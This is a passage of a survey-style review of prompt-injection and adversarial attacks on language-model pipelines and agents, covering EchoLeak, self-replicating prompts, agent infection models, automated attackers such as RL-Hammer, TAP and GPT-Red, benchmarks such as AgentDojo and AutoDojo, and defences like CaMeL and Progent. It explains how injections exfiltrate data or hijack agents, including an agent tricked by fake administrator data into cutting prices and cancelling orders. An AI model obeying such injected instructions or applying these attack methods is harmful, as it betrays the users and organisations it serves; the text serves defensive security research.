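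A fact-checking pipeline receives a claim, searches for evidence, compares the two and reports whether the claim is true. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked four such systems by rewording the claim, without adding anything to the evidence as corpus poisoning does. The attacker can query the system up to ten times per claim and sees only the final verdict, true or false. If an attempt fails, the attacker can't tell whether the search or the comparison withstood it.

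One language model rewrites the claim. A program then checks that the new version reads well and has nearly the same meaning, using two similarity scores and a judgement by GPT-4o for meaning. If the pipeline still gives the right verdict, a second language model uses the failed attempts to revise the first one's instructions. The process costs 30 to 50 cents per claim.

The researchers took 500 political statements from a fact-checking website. For comparison, they ran four older attacks that change single words or characters. Those attacks need probabilities, which the pipelines don't provide, so the researchers had to use a substitute model.

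| Pipeline | Source of evidence | Accuracy before attack | Best older attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions | The same, with claims simplified first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | Word matching | 61.0% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |
| Verifact | Google search | 82.4% | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ICL | Google search | 71.2% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
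| Perplexity | Live web search | 86.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 10.4% |

The last four columns are attack success rates. They appear to count only claims that the pipeline had judged correctly before the attack, since the paper also lists a rate of 0.23%, which is impossible with 500 claims. ClaimBuster's 97% is misleading because the attack usually made it reply "not enough information", which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, rather than judge a false claim true. It gave this reply because its search often finds nothing for a reworded claim.

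Bethany and colleagues connect a pipeline's resistance with three properties: how it finds evidence, how closely it combines search with comparison, and how accurate it is without an attack, but four systems are too few to separate these effects. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, since Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool. The difference between word matching and web search is much larger, clearly because a search for exact words fails when the words change.

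The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, harder to read, and full of words like "reportedly" and "might". A claim that something might have happened is easier to defend than a claim that it did, so a pipeline that changes its verdict on a hedged rewrite may be right. Three people helped calibrate the similarity scores on 200 other pairs of sentences, but nobody checked the meaning of the attack's own rewrites. The success rates probably include some that changed the meaning.

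Having another language model simplify each claim before the search cut the attack success rate by 40% to 65%. The researchers report no test against an attacker who knows about the simplifier.

### EchoLeak

An attacker who wants an assistant to leak a company's files must get past more stages than these. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents to answer employees' questions. An outsider could send an employee an email and later receive internal information, without the employee clicking on anything. In general terms, the attack combined these weaknesses:

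| Component | Weakness | Why it was limited by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for prompt injections | Missed instructions worded as if for the human recipient | An email that nobody retrieves has no effect |
| Retriever | Returned outsiders' emails together with internal files | Employees want answers based on their email |
| Language model | Followed text in a retrieved email | It could only write an answer for the employee |
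| Filter for outgoing links | Missed a less common way of writing a link | A link sends nothing until something opens it |
| Browser page | Loaded pictures automatically through approved Microsoft services | The request needs to contain a secret to do harm |

The model put internal information into the address of a picture, and the employee's browser passed the information on when it tried to load the picture. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said that no customers were affected. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration on a real product, not a known theft. It shows more than the tests on mock applications by Greshake and colleagues did, because it had to get past a large company's protections.

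### The probability of passing every stage

Suppose an attack on such an assistant has four stages. The injection filter lets the email through with a probability of 0.9. If it does, the retriever returns the email with a probability of 0.7. If the model then reads it, it follows the instructions with a probability of 0.5, and if it follows them, the information gets out with a probability of 0.6. The whole attack succeeds with a probability of

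$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.189$$

Each stage lets the attack through at least half the time, but together the stages stop it in about 81% of cases. Halving the probability that the attack passes any one stage halves its overall probability of success, and reducing that probability to zero at any stage stops the attack. However, an attacker can send more than one email. If ten attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.811¹⁰, or about 88%.

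The four numbers are conditional probabilities. Each applies only to attacks that passed the earlier stages, so testing the components separately doesn't measure them. Suppose a tester has 100 malicious emails. The filter lets 10 through, and the model, tested without the filter, obeys 50 of the 100. Multiplying the two rates predicts that 5 attacks will succeed. But the 10 emails that pass may be the ones that look most like ordinary requests, and the model may obey 9 of them. Or they may be so vague that the model obeys none. Only a test of the filter and the model together can distinguish these cases.

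### Messages that copy themselves

The output of one assistant can be the input of another. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described an *adversarial self-replicating prompt*, a text that causes a model to repeat it in its output and carry out a harmful task. They tested it on email assistants they had built, which used retrieved messages to draft replies.

The attacker sends one email, which the assistant stores. If the retriever returns that email when the user later answers somebody else, the model copies the malicious text into the reply, perhaps with private details from other messages. The new recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the process repeats. Greshake and colleagues had shown that an injected message could make an assistant forward it. Here the assistant needs no command to forward anything, because the user sends the reply.

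Each copy has to be retrieved, reproduced closely enough to work again, and sent to someone with a similar assistant. The experiment shows that these steps can happen in sequence, but not how far a message would spread among real users. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) traces the wider problem to agents that accept messages from one another without checking who wrote them. In its hypothetical example, an instruction hidden in a log file passes from a monitoring agent to an analyst agent and then to a third agent, which shuts down parts of the network without ever having read the log.

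### An infection model for agents

*Agent Smith*, a 2024 paper by Xiangming Gu and colleagues, treats this kind of spread like an epidemic. In each round of their simulation, the agents form random pairs. One agent in each pair retrieves a picture from its memory and asks a question about it, and the other answers and stores the picture. The attacker puts one adversarially perturbed picture into one agent's memory. The perturbation has to make the agent retrieve that picture and make both partners produce harmful output.

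Let p be the share of agents that carry the picture. An infected questioner passes it to an uninfected partner with probability β per round, and an infected agent recovers with probability γ, for example because newer pictures push the harmful one out of its memory. The share then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{\beta\, p\,(1-p)}{2} - \gamma p$$

The factor p(1 − p)/2 appears because half of the agents answer in any round, a share 1 − p of those are uninfected, and a share p of their partners are infected. If β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the number of infected agents at first grows by about 30% per round, fast enough to multiply by a thousand in roughly 26 rounds. It levels off when 1 − 2γ/β, or 75%, of the agents are infected. If γ is at least half of β (0.4 in this example), the infection dies out. A defence can therefore work without curing every agent, as long as recovery is fast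 enough compared with transmission.

Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents, and the single picture spread to almost all of them. The conditions were ideal for the attacker because all the agents used the same open model, LLaVA-1.5, and any two could meet. The patches by Aichberger and colleagues often failed on a closely related model, so β would probably be much lower among agents using different models. The equation gives the spread for a given rate of transmission, but β and γ are unknown for real networks of agents.

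### A compromised software package

In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a software package that many programs use to call language models from different companies. Such a package may hold the passwords for all of those models, so malicious code in it can affect a whole pipeline. The altered package ran as installed software and was not an input to a model, and the damage it did would not have depended on any flaw in the models. The attack was therefore not an adversarial example, even in the broad sense.

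Incidents like this are *software supply-chain attacks*, and the defences are ordinary software security measures, such as checking where a package comes from and installing only known versions. Counting them as attacks on machine learning would make it harder to say what a robustness test should cover.

### Separating instructions from data

Several research groups have tried to protect agents with rules outside the model rather than defences trained into it. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, uses two language models and an interpreter. For example, a user might ask an agent to send the quarterly report to the address in Tom's last email.

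1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find Tom's last email, extract an address from it, send the report to that address.
2. The second model reads the email and extracts the address. It can't call any tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and attaches a label, called a *capability*, to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it.
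4. Before the report goes out, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address comes from an email and its owner has no right to read the report, the interpreter blocks the action or asks the user.

An instruction in Tom's email to delete all files has no effect, because the program was complete before anyone opened the email. A false address in the email could still enter the program as data, so the fourth step is necessary.

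FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trustworthy and one for who may see it. Anything computed from several pieces gets the least trusted and most restrictive labels among them. A summary of a public web page and a finance file is therefore untrusted and restricted to the finance department. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it can't take actions that require trusted data. To keep those actions available, the agent can store a web page in a variable and pass it on without reading it.

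Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare these designs with security models from the 1970s, in which a program that has read untrusted data may not change trusted data. The guarantee depends on fixed rules, so persuasive wording can't weaken it. It covers only what the rules cover, however:

- A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, since the rules restrict actions and not the content of answers. CaMeL's designers exclude this case explicitly.
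- The labels have to be correct. Both systems trust the user's own words, so text that a user has copied from a malicious page counts as trusted. In the deployed form of FIDES, data without a label also counts as trusted.
- Information can leak indirectly. CaMeL's designers showed two such leaks in their own system. In one, whether an action happens reveals something about the secret it depended on, and in the other, an attacker deliberately causes an error.
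- Some tasks need untrusted text to decide what happens, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one. The system then has to ask the user, who may get used to agreeing.

CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the same agent without a defence. It used nearly three times as much text, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. Choi and colleagues measured a much larger penalty, but they used another model and CaMeL's strict mode, which also restricts every step that depends on a decision made from untrusted data. This restriction is meant to prevent leaks like the first one, so the stronger guarantee probably accounts for much of the difference. Narisetty and colleagues list no comparable overall figure for FIDES.

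### An adaptive test of one such defence

Nearly all of these results come from static tests. Adaptive attacks had already broken many defences trained into models, so Narisetty and colleagues asked whether defences outside the model would hold up better. They tested only Progent, not CaMeL or FIDES. A language model writes Progent's policy for tool calls and can extend it during a task, which makes that model a possible weak point. To get the model to permit a harmful action, the adaptive attack presented the action as a routine step that the user had already approved.

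The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and attempted eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo workplaces. The table shows average attack success rates over three runs. The last row shows the average share of tasks completed under attack.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (office chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
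| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent reduced the success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that this was because the harmless wording designed for the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. In the workspace tasks, the small agent ignored the injections even without a defence, so those tasks don't show whether the defence works. The researchers, who work for a company that builds its products on this type of defence, tried one handwritten attack and no optimised one. They acknowledge that the result doesn't establish that such defences resist a serious adaptive attacker. With the defence, the agent also completed far fewer tasks and needed about fifteen times as many calls to a language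 model.

They suggest next trying an attack that uses only permitted actions. Choi and colleagues came close to this by planting false data, some of which got past Progent. The false data changes the information the agent relies on, not which tools it may use.

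## Testing agents with fixed and adaptive injections, 2024–2026

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

The workplaces in the Progent test came from AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others released in 2024. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, also from 2024, became standard tests of indirect prompt injection. Both combine an ordinary user request with an attacker's instruction placed in a tool's output.

InjecAgent, by Qiusi Zhan and others, has 1,054 test cases built from 17 tools that users need and 62 that attackers might misuse. Some attacks do direct harm, such as giving a stranger access to the user's home, and others look up private data and send it to the attacker. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that InjecAgent scores agents on prepared inputs rather than whole tasks. The agent receives the user's request and a tool result that already contains the injection, and a program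 checks which tool the agent calls next. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the injection in 24% of cases. Adding a fixed sentence that told the agent to prioritize the injection nearly doubled that rate.

AgentDojo runs the agent's whole loop in one of four simulated settings: a bank, a travel-booking service, a Slack chat, or an office with email, calendar and files. The agent's tools change the simulation, so a payment lowers the account balance. The injection goes where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email. Afterwards, a program inspects the final state to see whether the agent carried out the injected instruction, such as sending money or a message. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, chose AgentDojo partly because this check distinguishes a real action from an agent's false claim to have acted.

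Besides the attack success rate, the benchmark reports two measures of usefulness. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, and *utility under attack* is the share it completes when an injection is present. If an agent faces ten attacks and completes only the user's task in four runs, both tasks in two, only the attacker's task in one and neither in three, its utility under attack is 60% and the attack success rate is 30%. An agent that stopped work at the first suspicious sentence would score 0% on both.

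*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter PromptGuard on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against an attack that imitates the markers between messages. The filter cut the attack success rate from 46.2% to 0.2%, but utility under attack also fell, from 31.9% to 16.2%, because the software discards the whole tool result when it detects an injection.

In AgentDojo's first tests, models completed less than 66% of the 97 user tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents, and a second model that screened tool results for injections lowered that rate to 8%.

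### Fixed attacks lose their effect

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that by mid-2025 the fixed attacks in such benchmarks no longer worked on the leading models. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack against Claude Haiku 4.5 without a defence, it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. As in Progent's workspace tests, the rate was too low to show whether an added defence works.

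Many open models were still vulnerable. In tests by He and colleagues, five fixed attacks succeeded in an average of 47% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 18% against Qwen3.6-27B, released in 2026.

Fixed attacks also regain their effect when the test changes. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) placed simple injections in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, such as research papers, résumés, code changes and email threads. They estimate that most earlier benchmarks used texts of a few hundred tokens at most. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had success rates near 0% on the older tests. On artificial research papers, the model always gave the score specified in the injection.

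An injection's success also depends on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that writes a workshop announcement from planning notes. An injection might ask it to print a slogan instead, or to write the announcement with the wrong starting time. A model that has learned to reject obvious changes of subject may still accept the wrong time. With three attempts per sample, the larger Meta-SecAlign 70B followed injections with ordinary fixed goals in 3.2% of cases, and those whose goal was an incorrect version of the right answer in 36.7%. Gong and colleagues fixed these attacks in advance too, so the increase did not require an attacker who adapts to the model.

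### Twelve defences and a trained attacker

In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero. Several of the researchers had earlier used adaptive attacks to break defences for image classifiers, and they took the same approach here.

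The automated attacks repeatedly propose injections, run them against the defended system, score the results and use the scores to propose better ones. The proposals come from gradients, reinforcement learning or a search in which one language model rewrites promising injections and another rates how close the agent came to the attacker's goal. The search keeps a varied set of candidates from one generation to the next so that it doesn't narrow to one idea too early.

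These attacks pushed the success rate above 90% for most of the twelve defences. More than 500 people also attacked defended systems in an online contest with prizes, and together they got past every defence. Ma and colleagues call the study a valuable worst-case test but object that it assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and a lot of computing power. People also helped produce many of the attacks, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

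The same month, Yuxin Wen and others described RL-Hammer, a language model trained to write injections. For each attacker goal, it writes a group of candidates. A candidate gets a reward r of 1 if the target agent obeys it and 0 otherwise. Training then makes each candidate more or less probable according to its *advantage*:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If two of eight candidates succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. The successful ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from the group, so a very robust target is hard to train against.

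The method uses only whether each attack succeeded or failed, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. Wen and others reported success rates of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give the lowest priority to instructions in tool results.

### The Gray Swan competition

In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people attacked 13 leading models without such tools. They made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, which covered tool use, programming and control of a computer. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

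The competition's percentages are much lower than those of Nasr and others, but they measure successes as a share of all attempts, including first guesses and failed experiments. An attacker who finds one working injection after 99 failures has a success rate of 1% by that measure, but has still broken the scenario.

### AutoDojo

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to give other researchers an adaptive test they could run cheaply. It uses the tasks of AgentDojo and of AgentDyn, a later benchmark with more open-ended tasks, but generates new injections for every combination of agent and defence. The attacker has no information about which defence is in place, and its only feedback is how often an injection worked.

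The program starts with injections from earlier attacks and ranks them by success. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new injection. The program tests the new injection on several user requests that lead the agent to the same poisoned text, and scores it by the number of requests for which the agent follows the injection. After six rounds, the program returns the best new injection.

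The table gives attack success rates for agents that use GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | AgentDojo's fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter that detects injections | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, another such filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which limits tool calls to a plan and also screens for injections | 2.6% | 6.4% |

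PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack, so the older test did not reveal its weakness. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%, which shows that the result depends on the model as well as the filter. PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced benign utility by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed text the agent needed.

Defences that restrict actions or track where data came from resisted attacks better. With Progent, the attack success rate under AutoDojo was 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models.

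How much the user's request specified also mattered. Ma and colleagues distinguished requests that fully specify an action, those that leave some details to a document (such as paying the amount on a bill), and those that leave the action itself open (such as doing everything on a to-do list). Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything and in 54.2% when it left the action open. An injection in a to-do list can look like one more item, so it doesn't have to sound like an order to the agent.

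AutoDojo did better against PIGuard than any of four earlier adaptive attacks, the best of which reached 18.1%. All were limited to the same small number of runs, which may put attackers that need long training, such as RL-Hammer, at a disadvantage.

### Gradients and tree search

Hofer and colleagues compared two methods developed for jailbreaking. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which produced the optimised suffixes of 2023, uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, much as HotFlip does. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which uses no gradients, one language model writes several versions of an injection, another scores the agent's response to each, and the program refines the best versions and drops the rest.

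They tested both on 80 combinations of a user task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo. For each combination they ran the optimisation four times and tried every resulting injection six times. In the "single-task" version, the attacker knows the user's request. In the "universal" version, the attacker looks for text that works with many requests.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
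|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | under 1%, transferred |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1%, transferred |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

GCG needs a model's weights, so the researchers could test it on GPT-5 only by reusing injections optimised on small open models. These almost always failed on GPT-5, although injections optimised on Qwen3-4B worked fairly often on larger models of the same family.

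The gradient was of little use even with access to the weights. When Hofer and colleagues replaced it with random choices of tokens, the attack succeeded in about 33% of cases in two of the settings, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. An estimate for one token poorly predicts whether an agent will call the right tool with the right arguments. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent is robust, as it was for the image defences that masked their gradients.

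The strength of the attacking model had a much larger effect. Universal TAP succeeded in 45.2% of cases on Qwen3-4B with GPT-5 as the attacker, compared with 10.7% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Safety training also sometimes hindered the attacks. GPT-5-mini refused many requests to write an injection, and some of the injections it did write contained warnings to the target that they were malicious.

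### Sixteen cooperating agents

In November 2026 a group at Google DeepMind led by Alexey Kurakin, who had photographed printed adversarial examples ten years earlier, asked whether prompt injection had been solved in the most robust models. The group built 100 artificial scenarios from 249 tools in 53 domains. Each scenario combines a user's request from one domain with an attacker's goal from another. In one example, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record particular blood pressure and heart rate values with a health tool.

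The attacker's goals are deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to send a password to a stranger because the request looks dangerous, even if it would follow other instructions in a tool result. With harmless goals, the test measures whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source. Kurakin and colleagues argue that following even harmless instructions from an attacker matters for security, because the attacker may be able to combine them. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine tasks that together amount to a ransomware attack.

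The injection goes into the result of the last tool call that the user's request needs, and the program scores only the model's next step. Choosing the tool the attacker wants earns 0.4 points, and the other 0.6 is split evenly among the tool's arguments. Suppose the tool takes three arguments and the model gets two right but gives the third the wrong value. The attack scores 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2, plus 0.02 for including the third argument, or 0.82. An attack counts as successful only above 0.99, so this one fails, but the attacker can see from the partial score that it was close.

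The attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can test 20 injections, for a total of 320 queries per scenario. Every team starts with a different strategy from a database of ideas that worked against an older Gemini model. The agents can look up the best injections found so far by their own team or by all teams, leave notes for their partners, and read summaries of the other teams' notes. The search ends when one injection succeeds or the queries run out.

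With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the targets resisted in these shares of the scenarios:

| Target | Resisted for 150 queries | Resisted for all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Argon was by far the most robust target, but attackers still broke about a third of its scenarios. In the main comparison of attackers, three weaker Gemini models broke none of them within 150 queries, so a tester who had only those models would have reported perfect resistance. The strongest attackers consulted the shared results more often and were better at making their tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task.

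The fixed strategy database may also have limited the attack. In another test, Argon started with an empty database and added every success to it for use in later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance at 150 queries fell from 34% to 5%.

These figures don't measure how often an attacker could harm someone who uses a Gemini product. The researchers switched off the external defences that Google normally places around Gemini, and the attackers saw how the target responded to each attempt. A model might also have recognised and refused a harmful goal. A smaller test kept the external defences on and used 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Attacking agents using GLM-5.3 broke 6 of the 80 with up to 25 queries each, while an existing open-source attack broke 2. The success rate was much lower than in the main test, but the attacker was weaker and had far fewer queries, so the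 difference can't be attributed to the external defences alone.

### Ten attempts and a hundred

Anthropic reported that, on a set of attacks from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These figures are separate from the competition's overall rate. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate for k attempts would be 1 − 0.953ᵏ, or about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

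The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so further attempts mostly go to the hard ones. The figures fit well with a simple model in which attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and each attempt has an independent 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%.

| Attempts | Reported | Same 4.7% chance everywhere | Two kinds of scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
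| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The fit doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe. If each attempt on them had a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding, a hundred attempts would almost never include a success, but an automated attacker could make many more. The attempts may also be so similar that a model that resists one will probably resist the next, even in a scenario where a different kind of attack would succeed.

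Two attacks with similar average success rates can therefore pose different threats. Against GPT-5, the single-task and universal versions of TAP had average success rates of 4.5% and 4.7%. Over the four optimisation runs, however, the single-task version succeeded at least once on about 14% of the task combinations, and the universal version on 30%. Hofer and colleagues explain that the single-task version worked more reliably on fewer combinations.

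An attacker who learns from failures can offset the effect of hard scenarios. Argon lost 13% of its scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. At a constant success rate per query, it would have lost about 26% by the 320th. With 100 scenarios, the difference could be due to chance, though it would be expected if the agents' attempts improved over time.

More recent company figures are lower. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, report that attacks from the Gray Swan arena succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these attacks were written earlier, for other models. Argon could resist nearly all of them and still lose 34 scenarios to the agents, because only the agents could adapt their attacks to Argon's responses.

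### GPT-Red

Developers also train models on successful attacks, as Mądry and colleagues did with altered images. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an attacker and several defending models together. They started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

In each round, the program picks a task for the defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address. The attacker may edit one tool result or a few unimportant files, and it can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Both learn from the result. The attacker often settled on a narrow set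 of tricks when it faced a single defender, so the researchers trained it against many defenders.

GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates the target's reasoning, and the target continued that text as if it had produced it. In scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it succeeded more often than the human participants had. It also attacked a real vending machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 by adding false data that made its message appear to come from an administrator. It also made the agent order a costly item to sell at that price and cancel another customer's order.

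OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out whole types of task, including programming with an agent. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and up to 89%. When GPT-Red attacked it in the Gray Swan scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. It resisted all but one of the human attacks from the competition, and the researchers attribute that one to a grading error.

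The held-out tasks are good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned to resist more than a list of known attacks. But most of the strong attacks in these tests came from GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker with different methods might succeed more often. On the other hand, the tests left out the other protections in OpenAI's products, so the attack success rates may overstate the danger to users.

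### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

To test whether finding more successful attacks helps a developer train a more robust agent, He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer and a similar trained attacker, PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and yielded 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith yielded only slightly more injections than RL-Hammer, 1,783 to 1,671.

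The researchers trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to copy the actions it took when there was no injection. In reinforcement learning, it chooses its own actions and gets a reward if it completes the user's task without obeying the attacker. The researchers then ran three new attacks on 40 AgentDojo task combinations. The table shows the highest success rate among the three attacks.

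| Model and type of training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large, and the other two amount to one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose these 40 combinations because simple attacks had already succeeded on them with an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore reflect results on known weak spots rather than in ordinary use.

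He and colleagues think that the attackers repeated themselves. An attacker that finds one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can collect rewards by reusing it on hundreds of tasks. Both attackers have extra rewards or settings meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had seen it satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

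To test the explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. They measured how well the list accounted for attacks from outside the collection. For both attackers, this measure stopped improving early in training, although the number of injections kept growing. The measure relies on a language model's ratings, which nobody has compared with human judgements. The researchers don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

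They also built an attacker that gets an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy not yet on the list. It collected more injections than either of the others, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, and training on them gave the lowest attack success rate in all four comparisons, between 2.5% and 20%, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. Supervised training gave the most robust agents but made them less useful. On PISmith's attacks, it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to 16%.

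Their complete method, PIPETTE, also trains the agent to check before every action that the action serves the user's request. All four models tested still completed about the same share of ordinary tasks as before. Against attackers that could revise an injection about 250 times, the success rate on GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92.5% to 10.0%, and the rates on two other models were 5% or lower. The attacking model had only 4 billion weights, however, and PIPETTE has not yet been tested against a stronger one. Argon resisted every attack from weaker attackers but not every attack from a stronger one.

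## What the earlier benchmarks still measure

A RobustBench score measures how well a classifier withstands an attacker who knows its weights and may change every pixel value by up to a small, fixed amount. The score is stronger evidence about other kinds of attack when they share more of these conditions.

| Threat | Attacker's goal | Permitted change | Part attacked | Measure of success | Is a RobustBench score evidence? |
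|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded images | Any wrong label | Every pixel value, by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet | One image classifier | Share of images still labelled correctly | Yes, for that network, those images and that bound |
| Physical objects | A chosen wrong label, or no detection | Any colours on a sticker, patch or surface that a camera can record | Camera, object detector and classifier | Share of photographs, video frames or drives | Very little, because the changes far exceed the bound |
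| Planted documents | A false answer or a refusal | Any new text, usually in a limited number of documents | Retriever and language model | Share of questions that end as the attacker wants | No |
| Injected instructions | An action the user didn't request | Anything a third party can put in front of the agent | Language model that calls tools | Share of scenarios in which the action happens, within a stated number of attempts | Not for text; for perturbed pictures, only if the tested network is the agent's own image encoder |
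| Multi-component attacks | A leak, a wrong verdict or another failure of the whole system | Anything that gets past every stage | The connections between components | Share of attempts that succeed from start to finish | No |

Only the first row matches the test completely. For example, even a classifier with a perfect score would not defend against the image-scaling attack in the last row.

The test still measures progress on the problem it was designed for. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 ImageNet network by Zeyu Wang and others that scored 71% at a bound of 4/255, compared with 27.6% for the network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020. The 2024 network had about a billion weights and five billion training examples. But each score applies to only one network, and few agents contain a network from the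 leaderboard.

### Robust image encoders in language models

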